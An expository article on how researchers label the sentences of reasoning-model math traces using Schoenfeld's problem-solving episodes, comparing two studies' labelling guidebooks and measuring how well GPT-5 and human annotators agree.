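# Labelling Reasoning-Model Traces with Schoenfeld's Problem-Solving Episodes

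## Schoenfeld's episodes and why they were applied to models

Episode labelling is a way to describe how a language model works through a mathematics problem. An annotator (a person or a second model) labels each sentence the model wrote before its final answer with a kind of activity, such as reading the question, planning, calculating or checking. The categories come from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher who developed them from recordings of people working on unfamiliar problems. He set out an early version in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (1981), but work on language models usually cites his 1985 book, *Mathematical Problem Solving*.

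Two papers from the University of Maryland applied Schoenfeld's categories to models. In the first, *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (the SAT study), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled by hand what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in answer to 38 questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. A few months later, in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (the ThinkARM study, named after its labelling framework), Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models.

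### Thinking aloud as data

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person says when asked to voice whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. In the late 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether such talk was evidence of anything. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people's reports on their own thinking have limited value, partly because people invent mental events. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied with a paper in 1980 and a book in 1984. They defended some kinds of report but warned against accounts collected after the event. They also distinguished voicing thoughts, which in their view need not disturb the thinking, from describing and explaining it, which can.

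Schoenfeld ran into this dispute when he asked the US National Science Foundation for videotape equipment in 1978. In *Uses of Video in Understanding and Improving Mathematical Thinking and Teaching* (2016), he recalls that the reviewers mainly wanted to know why he needed it. He answered that without video there would be no record of a student's reference to a line as she draws it, the way a figure changes, or the signs that two people are attending to the same thing or working separately. He later watched some of the tapes more than 50 times.

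Much of the talk on such tapes is conversation. The student attempts that Schoenfeld presents as examples in his 1992 handbook chapter, *Learning to think mathematically*, are by pairs working as a team. In *Process Regulation in the Problem-Solving Processes of Fifth Graders*, Rott (2013) used Schoenfeld's scheme on about 100 attempts by German children aged 10 to 12. He dropped the think-aloud instruction to avoid interrupting the children and relied on what those in each pair said to one another. The size of the original collection is also less certain than the two model studies suggest. They describe hundreds of hours of recordings, but Schoenfeld wrote in 1992 of "more than a hundred" videotapes of students, and the student session he describes in most detail was limited to twenty minutes.

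### From transcript to timeline

The coder first cuts the recording into episodes. In the 1985 definition, which Rott quotes, an episode is a period in which a person or group works on one large task, or on closely related tasks that serve the same goal. Episodes are meant to be large, "macroscopic chunks" in Schoenfeld's phrase, because the coder is looking for the major turning points in a solution. A change of calculation does not start a new episode if the solver is still pursuing the same goal.

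Next the coder names each piece. Schoenfeld reported that the episodes fell fairly naturally into six categories. The table illustrates them with a problem from his 1992 chapter. Two straight lines cross, and a point P lies on one of them. The solver must use a straightedge and compass to construct a circle that is tangent to both lines and touches one of them at P.

| Episode | What the solver is doing | On the circle problem |
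|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading or rereading the problem | Going back to the statement to see which line P is on |
| Analysis | Examining the problem in a coherent, structured way | Working out that the centre must lie on the perpendicular to the first line at P |
| Exploration | Looking into parts of the problem with much less structure | Sketching circles of various sizes to see what turns up |
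| Planning | Deciding on all or part of a solution | Settling on drawing that perpendicular and the bisector of the angle, and using the point where they cross |
| Implementation | Carrying out a plan | Drawing the two lines and the circle |
| Verification | Checking a solution | Proving that the circle also touches the second line |

Analysis and exploration are the hardest pair to tell apart, since both come before any plan and the difference is one of degree.

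The coder then graphs the result. In the examples Schoenfeld printed in 1992, the horizontal axis shows elapsed time from zero to twenty minutes, each of the six activities has its own row, and bars show when the solver was engaged in each activity. A reader can quickly see whether the solver spent the session on one activity or moved among several.

The last step is to examine the junctures between episodes, where Schoenfeld wrote in his 1985 book that "managerial decisions (or their absence) will make or break a solution". In an example from the 1992 chapter, two students began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption, noticed this within minutes and tried something else. The second approach was also poor and led them into eight and a half minutes of complicated computation. Then one of them said that they were getting nowhere and should start over, and they found a solution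 soon afterwards. A coder learns much more from their decision to abandon the computation than from how well they carried it out.

Schoenfeld also recorded local assessments, which he defined as "an evaluation of the current state of the solution at a microscopic level". These passing remarks can occur within an episode or between two. Small triangles mark them on the graph of a mathematician's attempt. One marks the mathematician's comment that he did not know exactly where to start, after which he analysed the problem for two minutes.

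Coding episodes takes judgment. Rott had trouble coding reliably at first, as Schoenfeld had warned, and had to sharpen the descriptions of the episodes. His raters then reached more than 70 percent agreement on where to divide the sessions into episodes and more than 85 percent on how to label them. At least two people coded every session and recoded it together where they differed. Rott cites Schoenfeld for this practice.

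### Control as well as knowledge

Schoenfeld used the timelines to support an argument about why people fail. He used the word "control" for what he saw at the transitions between episodes. Researchers now call it monitoring and self-regulation, which means keeping track of how the work is going and acting on what one notices. It is part of metacognition, a person's knowledge and management of their own thinking. He made control concrete in his problem-solving classes by walking up to groups of students at any moment and asking what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. Early in the term, they generally could not answer.

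Schoenfeld summed up this line of research as "it's not just what you know; it's how, when, and whether you use it". His favoured illustration is the mathematician, who had fewer of the relevant facts and procedures ready than most of the students but solved the problem when the vast majority of them did not. One case is weak evidence, though Schoenfeld held that the contrast was typical. He also wrote that good control gives a solver the opportunity to succeed, but that solving an unfamiliar problem still depends to a significant degree on luck and prior knowledge.

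The SAT study states Schoenfeld's claim slightly more strongly than he did. It says that expert performance depends less on knowledge than on managing planning, monitoring and evaluation, which ranks management above knowledge. The ThinkARM study is closer to what Schoenfeld wrote, saying only that superior knowledge alone does not distinguish good performance.

### Whether monitoring was an episode

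Both model studies use a label called Monitor, for sentences such as "But wait, hold on", and both treat it as a later addition to Schoenfeld's list. They differ on its origin. Li, Zhang and colleagues list six original episodes and introduce Monitor as an extra category while explaining their own annotation method. Li, Fan and colleagues write that Schoenfeld's framework "ultimately" had seven episodes, with Monitor added last, but do not say who added it.

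Schoenfeld's writing supports the count of six. His 1992 graphs, published seven years after the book, still have six rows, and they mark the mathematician's comments on his progress with triangles on the timeline, outside the rows. The 1992 chapter lists monitoring as one of five aspects of mathematical thinking, alongside the knowledge base, problem-solving strategies, beliefs and affects, and practices. In that sense, monitoring is something a solver does well or badly over a whole attempt. Other frameworks did make it a stage. For example, the education researcher Carole Greenes's 1995 model, which Li, Zhang and colleagues review, had a stage of monitoring and evaluation. But the Monitor episode is probably best regarded as an adaptation for model output, and it would be a mistake to cite it as Schoenfeld's finding.

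Making Monitor a label lets researchers calculate its percentage, as they can for any other label. Schoenfeld marked monitoring with triangles that took up no time on his graph, so it had no share of a student's twenty minutes. Li, Zhang and colleagues also define Monitor as a transition between episodes that typically takes the form of self-monitoring or hesitation, whereas Schoenfeld kept transitions and monitoring separate.

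Rott's team could not code Schoenfeld's local assessments reliably from the description and examples in the 1985 book, and used a different system for metacognitive remarks, with about twenty codes. When they applied it to roughly a quarter of their sessions, they found metacognitive activity at almost every juncture between episodes. This is some evidence that self-monitoring occurs where the activity changes, though it is harder to recognise in a single remark.

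### Pólya's phases

The best-known account of mathematical problem solving predates Schoenfeld's. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya divided the work into four phases: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back. The phases are advice on what a solver should do next, and teachers use them that way. Some early studies tagged transcripts with Pólya's phases, but Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that the phases describe an ideal attempt and do not separate many of the activities within each one.

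When a student reads a problem, tries things more or less at random for twenty minutes and stops, Schoenfeld's scheme labels what she did as exploration and shows on a graph how long it lasted. Pólya's scheme can record only that she skipped most of the steps.

Rott describes Schoenfeld's framework as built on Pólya's list of questions and guidelines, and he returned to Pólya's suggestions when his coders needed clearer descriptions. Li, Zhang and colleagues decided against other frameworks for similar reasons. Bloom's taxonomy classifies educational objectives, and the three phases of John Mason and his co-authors (entry, attack and review) were meant for teaching. Greenes's stages follow a fixed order, which poorly suits a solver who keeps returning to earlier steps.

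### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, and the text of that reasoning is its trace. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Developers train this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, or through further training on high-quality worked solutions. Earlier chat models also wrote out steps, but briefly. On the olympiad-level problems of the ThinkARM study, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,250 tokens per response (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 690 for GPT-4o. Some companies withhold the trace, but DeepSeek-R1's is open to inspection, which is why Li, Zhang and colleagues chose it.

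A trace looks much like a think-aloud protocol. It is in ordinary language, runs in order from the question to the answer, and has phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" throughout. Li, Zhang and colleagues base their case for Schoenfeld's theory on this resemblance. They observe that a model typically restates the problem, analyses possible strategies, plans and then calculates, and that when the problem proves difficult, it tries other methods and checks what it has written. They add that traces suit the analysis better than human recordings do, because the changes of activity appear in the text itself and paragraphs and sentences provide ready-made boundaries. They also argue that the theory is needed because it deals with regulation, and models are known to regulate and check their own work poorly.

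The evidence for the resemblance comes from reading traces. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not label the same traces with Pólya's phases or Greenes's stages to see which scheme fitted better. The orderly part of the sequence (restate, analyse, plan, calculate) would also describe many textbook solutions. Exploring and checking are stronger evidence of the resemblance, since polished solutions usually leave them out.

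Li, Fan and colleagues base their argument less on models' similarity to people. Researchers usually compare reasoning models by accuracy and length, but neither measure shows which parts of a trace are understanding, search or checking. This matters for overthinking, where a longer trace brings no better answer. Episode labels describe a trace at a scale between the single token and the whole response, and they could help researchers study overthinking even if the similarity to human solvers is shallow.

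Rott's raters agreed least on where to divide the work into episodes, and labelling sentence by sentence removes that decision. But the end of a sentence is not a juncture in Schoenfeld's sense. The 38 responses in the SAT study contain 3,087 sentences, about 81 each, while twenty minutes of a student pair's work might contain a handful of episodes. Many of the sentences in a response belong to a longer activity that cannot be identified from the sentence alone. For example, a model checking its answer may first state how it will check it, and an annotator then has to choose between planning and verification for a sentence that is plainly both.

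## The labels, the rules for assigning them, and the unit that is labelled

Annotators in both studies worked from a guidebook that gives a definition, cue phrases and at least one example for each label. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote the first version for the SAT study. Li, Fan and colleagues revised it for the ThinkARM study, kept most of the wording, and applied it to a much larger and more varied collection of responses.

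### The two collections of responses

Li, Zhang and colleagues began with 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT question bank, which sorts them into 19 skills such as linear functions, percentages and circles. They collected DeepSeek-R1's responses and chose 38, two for each skill, for people to label. These responses contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences, an average of about 24 paragraphs per response and 3.4 sentences per paragraph.

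Two of the authors tested a draft of the guidebook on five responses each and revised the definitions that proved ambiguous. Three trained annotators then labelled the remaining responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAT questions are only moderately difficult and suggest olympiad problems as a next step.

In the ThinkARM study, Li, Fan and colleagues drew 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept the mix of mathematical fields close to that of the full benchmark. Fifteen models each attempted every problem, producing 1,500 responses with 410,991 sentences in total, an average of 274 per response.

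Seven of the models are reasoning models with open traces: DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning, and Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on. Five answer without a long trace: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, and Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The remaining three (Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1-mini and o3-mini) reason before answering, but their traces were not available, so the collection includes only their final responses. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025.

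The seven models with open traces wrote nearly nine-tenths of the text because their responses are much longer. For these models, a label sequence covers the trace and continues into the final response that the user sees.

People labelled a small part of this collection, 7,067 sentences from nine of the problems, as a gold set for choosing an annotator model. GPT-5 labelled the full collection in batches. For each batch it received the guidebook, the problem, the whole response, earlier sentences with the labels it had given them, and the new sentences. It had to return one label and a short reason for each new sentence. GPT-5 could therefore use both earlier and later parts of the response as context, as a human reader could. But a mistake in one batch could influence the next, because GPT-5's earlier labels were part of its input.

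Li, Fan and colleagues also labelled two smaller collections. One contains four models' responses to 50 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The other comes from three models whose developers had trained them to reason more briefly.

### The eight labels

The SAT study uses seven of the labels below, and the ThinkARM study adds Answer. The cue phrases come from the ThinkARM guidebook.

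| Label | What the sentence does | Typical cue phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats facts or the goal from the problem, with no inference | "We are given...", "The question asks..." |
| Analyze | Recalls a theorem, introduces a symbol or deduces a relationship with certainty, without calculating | "According to...", "This implies that..." |
| Plan | Commits to a next step or to a whole strategy | "Next, we will...", "We need to..." |
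| Implement | Does the work, for example by calculating, substituting values, drawing a diagram or listing cases | "Substituting x=2, we get...", "Expanding the expression..." |
| Explore | Suggests an idea or makes a guess without committing to it | "Maybe we can try...", "What if we consider..." |
| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is correct, effective or simple | "Let me double-check...", "This is consistent with..." |
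| Monitor | Marks a pause, a hesitation or a shift in thought, with little mathematical content | "Wait...", "Hmm...", "Let me think." |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem itself, whether final or provisional | "The answer is...", "Hence, the result is..." |

The cue phrases are a poor guide on their own. Phrases that begin with "Let's" appear under six of the eight labels: "Let's recall that..." (Analyze), "Let's proceed by..." (Plan), "Let's denote x=10..." (Implement), "Let's try..." (Explore), "Let's confirm..." (Verify) and "Let's see" (Monitor). "Therefore" can introduce a deduction (Analyze), the result of a calculation (Implement), a judgment that the answer is correct (Verify) or the answer itself (Answer).

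Both guidebooks instruct annotators to judge a sentence by its primary function and to read it in context. Each sentence gets exactly one label, even if it serves several functions. For example, if a model writes "Wait, the problem says the sides are integers", the ThinkARM rules favour Read, which records the return to the problem but not the hesitation.

### Why ThinkARM has an Answer label

Schoenfeld's six episodes do not include the moment when a solver commits to an answer. That moment is easier to find in a model's response than in a student's conversation, because developers train models to present a final answer in a prescribed format. Li, Fan and colleagues added the Answer label to study this commitment separately from checking and hesitation. The SAT study had no separate label for sentences that commit to an answer, and the closest fit was usually Implement, which covers conclusions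 that follow from a calculation.

The label also applies to provisional answers. A reasoning model may give a value early in its trace, express doubt about it, and generate several thousand more tokens before giving the same value again. Labelling the early statement shows where the model first gave an answer and what it did next. The result of an intermediate step does not count as an answer, even if the model states it in the same words.

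Whether a sentence is Implement or Answer depends on the question. The ThinkARM guidebook kept a sentence from the earlier guidebook, "therefore, the sum of all possible values is 5", as an example of Implement. If the problem asks for that sum, the sentence also meets the definition of Answer. The definition suggests that Answer should take priority, but the guidebook has no rule for choosing between the two labels.

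### A worked example

Suppose the problem is to find the longer side of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. The invented solution below uses all eight labels.

| | Sentence | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question asks for the longer side of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. | Read | The sentence repeats the problem and adds nothing to it. |
| 2 | The perimeter is twice the sum of the length and the width. | Analyze | It recalls a relevant fact without calculating anything. |
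| 3 | Next, I will find that sum. | Plan | It commits to a step before taking it. |
| 4 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10. | Implement | It is a calculation. |
| 5 | Maybe we can try whole numbers that add up to 10. | Explore | It is a tentative suggestion, since the sides need not be whole numbers. |
| 6 | 9 × 1 = 9, 8 × 2 = 16, 7 × 3 = 21 and 6 × 4 = 24. | Implement | It lists and calculates cases, which counts as Implement even when it follows up a guess. |
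| 7 | Wait. | Monitor | It marks a pause and has no mathematical content. |
| 8 | Let me double-check: 2 × (6 + 4) = 20, which matches the perimeter. | Verify | It tests a candidate answer against a condition in the problem. |
| 9 | Therefore, the answer is 6. | Answer | It answers the question that the problem asked. |

The sentences in this solution are easy to label because each does one thing and most contain a cue phrase. Small changes in wording would make several of them much harder to label.

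### Analyze and Implement

The basic rule is to label a sentence Implement if it contains a concrete calculation, and Analyze if it explains or infers something without calculating. GPT-5 and the human annotators disagree more often over these two labels than over any other pair.

The SAT guidebook is inconsistent about which sentences count as Analyze. It defines Analyze as involving no concrete calculation, and a separate note warns annotators not to include sentences that substitute values. But its closing list of sentences that annotators are likely to misunderstand includes several from a solution about two lines that meet at (4, 1). One substitutes four coordinates into a formula to give a line's slope as (0 − 1)/(32/7 − 4), and another gives the line's equation as y = −7/4x + 8. The guidebook labels both Analyze, on the grounds that finding the slope is an "analytic calculation" and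 does not carry out "a pre-defined multi-step procedure".

The ruling makes more sense if Implement means carrying out a plan, as it did for Schoenfeld. A calculation with no plan before it could then be part of the analysis. But this gives annotators two tests, one for whether the sentence contains a calculation and one for whether it carries out a plan. The fourth sentence about the rectangle is Implement on both tests because the third announces the step. Without the third sentence, the ruling on slopes would favour labelling the fourth Analyze, while the basic rule would still favour Implement.

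The ThinkARM guidebook has the basic rule but not the list of difficult sentences. An annotator who followed it would probably label the slope calculation Implement. If Analyze takes up different amounts of text in the two studies, part of the difference may therefore come from the guidebooks.

New notation causes a similar problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues label the introduction of a symbol as Analyze and list "Let's denote..." among the cue phrases. Li, Fan and colleagues removed that phrase from the Analyze cues in their revision and made "setting up basic notations" part of Implement, with "Let's denote x=10..." as a cue. However, they still include introducing symbols in their definition of Analyze, and they kept a note in the section on Plan under which sentences such as "Let's denote..." count as Analyze because they introduce a variable.

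These passages could be reconciled by labelling a sentence Implement if it gives a symbol a value and Analyze if it introduces a symbol without one, since both notation cues under Implement give a symbol a value (the other is "Let me set a=1"). But the guidebook doesn't state this rule, so an annotator could find support for either label for a sentence like "Let's denote the longer side by x". Olympiad solutions often introduce a lot of notation, so this could affect a fair number of sentences.

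### Plan and Explore

Plan sentences commit to a next step ("Next, we will..."), while Explore sentences only suggest one ("Maybe we can try..."). Models also write many sentences that fall in between, and the guidebooks classify these mainly by their wording. "Let's find two numbers that add up to 10" would be Plan, but "Let's try 7 and 3" would be Explore. Li, Fan and colleagues also list "let's test..." as Verify. That label fits when the model is testing a result it already has, but "Let's test 7 and 3" could also begin a search, before there is any result to verify.

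Phrasing a sentence as a question can change its label. In their list of difficult sentences, Li, Zhang and colleagues assign Explore to one that ends by asking whether (4, 1) is the lines' point of intersection, "right?". They assign Analyze to a nearly identical sentence, which concludes that (4, 1) "must be the intersection point". The mathematics is the same in both, and only the model's expressed confidence differs.

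Plan can also be hard to separate from Analyze. In one of the guidebooks' examples of Analyze, the solver says that if they can put an equation into slope-intercept form, they can plug in y = 4 and solve for x. The sentence lays out the steps of a solution in order, but it is presumably not labelled Plan because the opening "if" shows that the solver has not yet decided to take them.

A bigger problem is that the Explore label can cover very little text. By definition, Explore includes trial calculations that the solver may later abandon, but a separate rule gives the label only to the suggestion itself, such as "Maybe we can try...". Any analysis, calculation or checking that follows is labelled Analyze, Implement or Verify. The sixth sentence about the rectangle is therefore labelled Implement, although the model is still only trying out numbers.

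Suppose a model suggests an approach in one sentence, calculates for 40 sentences and then gives up. Under this rule, only the first of those 41 sentences is labelled Explore. Schoenfeld's coders would probably have treated the whole stretch as exploration, as they did when students worked for a long time without a clear plan. The Explore label therefore shows how much text a model devotes to tentative ideas, but it is a poor measure of how much unstructured searching the model does.

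### Verify and Monitor

A sentence is labelled Verify if it evaluates something specific, such as a result, a step or a method. It is labelled Monitor if it is a short remark with no such content. "Wait, let me make sure" is Verify because it starts a check. Li, Zhang and colleagues label "Let me do that" Monitor because, in their view, the solver is pausing and has not outlined a course of action. They also label "Wait, perhaps the description is a bit confusing" Monitor, despite the tentative "perhaps", because the sentence is about the solver's own understanding.

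The most difficult ruling in the SAT guidebook concerns the sentence "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7", which begins with a Monitor cue, contains a calculation and appears to check a step. The guidebook calls it a "micro-check" and mentions self-monitoring in its explanation, but labels it Analyze, evidently to reserve Verify for a separate stage of checking. An annotator who had only the definitions could defend Monitor, Implement or Verify more easily than Analyze.

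Punctuation also affects the labels. If a model writes "Wait. The problem says the sides are integers.", then "Wait." is a separate sentence and is labelled Monitor. With a comma after "Wait", the same words form one sentence, which is labelled Read. A model that puts full stops after its interjections will therefore have more Monitor sentences than a model that writes as many interjections but follows them with commas.

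In practice, Monitor is the label for remarks that fit nowhere else, and both guidebooks describe it in roughly those terms. It is much narrower than what Schoenfeld called control. The students in his 1992 example made the kind of decision that interested him when they abandoned eight and a half minutes of computation. But if a model wrote "This approach is getting us nowhere", the sentence would probably be labelled Verify, which includes judging whether a method is effective. "Let's start over with a different method" would be labelled Plan, while an "Okay" at the start of a routine calculation would be labelled Monitor. A trace with very few Monitor sentences could therefore still show good control.

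Li, Fan and colleagues argue that the labels capture real differences in behaviour because the sentences under each label have a distinct vocabulary. The frequent words they report include "wrong" and "helpful" for Verify, "confusing" and "messy" for Monitor, "calculate" and "formalize" for Plan, and "suspect" and "maybe" for Explore. Words like "messy" suggest that GPT-5 used Monitor for some comments on progress as well as for bare interjections. But the vocabulary evidence is partly circular, because the guidebook lists "maybe" as a cue for Explore and "calculate" as a cue for Plan, so GPT-5 was instructed to sort sentences by some of the same words. "Suspect" and "formalize" are better evidence because they are not among the cues.

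### Sentences, paragraphs and episodes

A sentence can do one thing while being part of a longer activity of another kind. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues use "Plan during Verify" to describe a model planning how to check its answer.

They solved this by labelling paragraphs as well. Annotators first gave every paragraph of a response one of three labels, then labelled the individual sentences. A General paragraph belongs to the first attempt at the problem, an Explore paragraph investigates a possible new approach, and a Verify paragraph checks a result. A sentence can therefore be labelled Plan within a paragraph labelled Verify.

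Paragraph labels depend more on a passage's purpose than on its wording. Once a model begins a check with a phrase such as "To verify...", every paragraph of the check is labelled Verify, including routine algebra and the final boxed answer. Explore applies only when the model is looking for a new way to solve the whole problem. If it tries two ways of solving a single step, such as 3x = 6, the paragraph stays General, though individual sentences may be Explore. Paragraphs after the first attempt are typically Explore or Verify rather than General.

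This comes closer to Schoenfeld's method, but a paragraph is still not an episode. The annotators kept the model's paragraph breaks, so a researcher who wants episodes has to join neighbouring paragraphs with the same label. The General label also combines the reading, analysis, planning and implementation of the first attempt, which Schoenfeld kept apart, so it hides any decision to move from one to another. Every paragraph could be labelled General whether a student planned carefully or began calculating without a plan.

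Li, Fan and colleagues removed the paragraph labels and kept only the sentence labels, so that they had one uniform unit for combining results, comparing models and counting transitions across a large collection. They present this as a trade-off and do not claim that sentences are the better unit. Their guidebook's rule for Explore still refers to an "Explore episode at the paragraph level", which is left over from the older scheme.

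To see what is lost, suppose the model checks its answer to the rectangle problem in five short sentences instead of one.

| Sentence | Sentence label | Paragraph label in the SAT scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Let me double-check the answer. | Verify | Verify |
| Next, I will calculate the perimeter. | Plan | Verify |
| 6 + 4 = 10. | Implement | Verify |
| 2 × 10 = 20. | Implement | Verify |
| This is consistent with the problem. | Verify | Verify |

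All five sentences are part of a check, and the paragraph label records that, but the sentence labels mark only two of them as checking. In the original solution, the same check took one sentence, which was labelled Verify. A researcher who adds up the sentence labels would conclude that the second model spent a much smaller share of this passage on checking, when it had only split the same check into more sentences.

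An annotator could also label the two calculations Verify, since the instructions are to read each sentence in context. The cue phrases do not resolve this, because "Plugging it back in..." is a cue for Verify and "Substituting x=2, we get..." is a cue for Implement, but both describe the same operation. The human annotators sometimes chose Verify where GPT-5 chose Implement, and sometimes the reverse. Some of the checking in the ThinkARM collection is therefore probably labelled Implement, and the sentence labels do not show how much.

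The labels also depend on how much context the annotator has. GPT-5 had the whole response. An annotator model that saw only a sentence and the one before it could not tell that "2 × 10 = 20" is part of a check if the previous sentence was just "6 + 4 = 10".

The choice of unit also affects transitions. The five-sentence check goes from Verify to Plan, then to Implement, then back to Verify. Schoenfeld would have seen no juncture here, since the solver has the same goal throughout. In another trace, a step from Verify to Plan might mean that a check had failed and the model was starting again with a new method, which is the kind of decision his timelines were meant to reveal. Both cases count as the same transition in the ThinkARM data. With paragraph labels, a researcher could often tell them apart by checking whether the Plan sentence was still inside a Verify paragraph.

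## How far human and automatic annotators agree

Gaps in a guidebook matter less if annotators resolve them the same way. The usual check is to have two annotators label the same sentences and count how often they agree. Both studies compared models' labels with people's in this way, but neither gives a figure for how well people agreed with one another.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the percentage of sentences to which two annotators give the same label. Accuracy can be high for uninteresting reasons when one label is common. People labelled about a third of the ThinkARM gold set Implement, so an annotator who wrote "Implement" beside every sentence without reading any of them would be right a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept to their own mix of labels,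 then divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The annotator who always wrote "Implement" would get 0.

The calculation needs a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of labels from the two annotators occurs. Li, Fan and colleagues published one for GPT-5, with the human labels in the rows and GPT-5's in the columns. GPT-5 and the human annotators chose the same label for 6,733 of 7,799 sentences, so the observed agreement is 0.8633.

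Chance agreement takes one multiplication per label. People labelled 34.2 percent of the sentences Implement and GPT-5 labelled 38.2 percent Implement. If the two had chosen independently, both would have picked Implement for 0.342 × 0.382 = 0.130 of the sentences. Analyze adds 0.026, Verify adds 0.024 and the other five labels add 0.023 between them, which makes about 0.203 in total. Then:

κ = (0.8633 − 0.2026) / (1 − 0.2026) = 0.829

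GPT-5 achieved about 83 percent of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa counts all disagreements equally, so labelling a deduction Implement lowers the score as much as labelling it Read, although the first mistake is much easier to understand.

### How large the gold set is

The matrix contains 7,799 sentences, 732 more than the 7,067 that Li, Fan and colleagues give as the size of the gold set. The matrices for the three other models they tested have the same total.

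The most likely explanation is that 7,067 counts only the sentences from reasoning models. Li, Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy is 86.02 percent on responses from reasoning models and 89.34 percent on those from non-reasoning models. If the extra 732 sentences are from non-reasoning models, 654 correct labels would give 89.34 percent. That leaves 6,079 correct labels out of 7,067, which is 86.02 percent. The same arithmetic reproduces the published figures for two of the other three models exactly and the third to within 0.01 percentage points.

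The discrepancy has little effect on the results. The published accuracies and kappas fit the full 7,799 sentences. A few percentages in the text are slightly too high because Li, Fan and colleagues divided by 7,067. For example, they report that the Analyze sentences GPT-5 labelled Implement make up 3.2 percent of the data, but the correct figure is 2.9 percent.

The choice of responses in the gold set matters more. Fifteen models answering nine problems would produce 135 responses, or about 37,000 sentences at the collection's average of 274 per response. That is nearly five times the size of the gold set, so unless the nine problems drew unusually short responses, people labelled the output of only some of the 15 models. All nine problems are also olympiad-level, so the gold set does not test GPT-5's labels on the grade-school problems.

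The separate figures also show how kappa adjusts for chance agreement. GPT-5's accuracy was 3.3 points higher on non-reasoning responses than on reasoning traces, but its kappa was only 2.8 points higher (0.854 compared with 0.825). The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.27 for non-reasoning responses and 0.20 for reasoning traces, which would be expected if a single label dominates the non-reasoning responses.

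### Agreement between people

A kappa of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people would agree on the same sentences. If their kappa would also be about 0.83, GPT-5 is as good as a second human annotator, and a better model could hardly score higher. If it would be 0.95, GPT-5 makes many mistakes that a trained person would avoid. If it would be only 0.70, the gold set depends largely on how one annotator settled unclear cases.

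Li, Zhang and colleagues came closest to reporting this. After two of the authors ran the pilot, the team trained three annotators "until the inter-rater reliability reaches a certain level". They do not say what level they required, which measure they used, whether more than one person labelled each of the remaining responses, or how the annotators settled disagreements.

Li, Fan and colleagues don't report agreement between human annotators for the gold set either. They describe the set as "human-verified" in one place and manually annotated in another. These can be quite different procedures, because someone correcting a model's labels will tend to leave doubtful ones unchanged, while someone labelling from scratch has to decide every case.

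The more recent *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much scores may rise when people correct automatic labels instead of labelling from scratch. It divided reasoning traces into short steps, gave each step one of eight labels and marked how the steps depend on one another. It scored automatic annotation with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The best model scored 0.865 for the steps and 0.646 for the links between them against labels that people had made from scratch. The automatic pipeline scored 0.909 and 0.869 against the team's own corrections of its output. The two tests covered different traces, so the editing may not account for the whole increase. Still, it would be useful to know whether people labelled the ThinkARM gold set from scratch or corrected a model's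 labels.

Lee and colleagues also measured agreement between people, and they criticise earlier descriptions of trace structure for omitting this check. Their table of earlier schemes leaves out the two Schoenfeld studies, but the criticism applies to them too. Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, with two annotators independently labelling each trace. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 over 1,657 steps. Alpha is similar to kappa and can combine results from different pairs of annotators. Lee and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as highly reliable.

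This shows that people can label reasoning traces consistently, but ReasoningFlow annotators don't have to make some of the hardest decisions in the Schoenfeld guidebooks. A single label, Reasoning, covers deductions, calculations and new notation, so they never have to choose between Analyze and Implement. They can also split a sentence that does two things, so one that gives a value for x and then announces a check becomes two steps with two labels. Annotators still disagree in similar ways when the choices are similar. One labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula Reasoning and another labelled it Planning, much as a sentence that lays out a method can be Analyze or Plan in the Schoenfeld scheme.

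Merging Analyze and Implement would raise GPT-5's accuracy on the gold set from 86.3 to 89.4 percent, but kappa only from 0.829 to 0.844, because chance agreement would rise too. People using a somewhat simpler scheme therefore seem to agree with each other a little better than GPT-5 agrees with people. The comparison is loose, since the traces and most of the labels differed.

In a study of human problem solving, Rott's raters applied Schoenfeld's own categories to recordings of children and agreed on more than 85 percent of the labels, without correction for chance. If all six categories had been equally common, 85 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.82, and an uneven mix would give a lower value. GPT-5's agreement with people therefore looks similar to the agreement between trained human coders, though Rott's raters labelled stretches of activity rather than sentences.

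Rott's raters also resolved their disagreements together, so their final codes should be more reliable than their 85 percent agreement suggests. GPT-5 labelled the main ThinkARM collection without a second annotator to correct it.

### Automatic annotators in the SAT study

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three models on all their labelled data with four versions of the prompt. The first asked for labels without further guidance. The others added some examples with human labels, the guidebook, or both. The table gives the accuracy for sentences, with that for paragraphs in brackets.

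| Annotator model | No guidance | Examples | Guidebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.595 (0.444) | 0.604 (0.559) | 0.676 (0.740) | 0.681 (0.757) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.590 (0.460) | 0.628 (0.647) | 0.655 (0.723) | 0.626 (0.697) |
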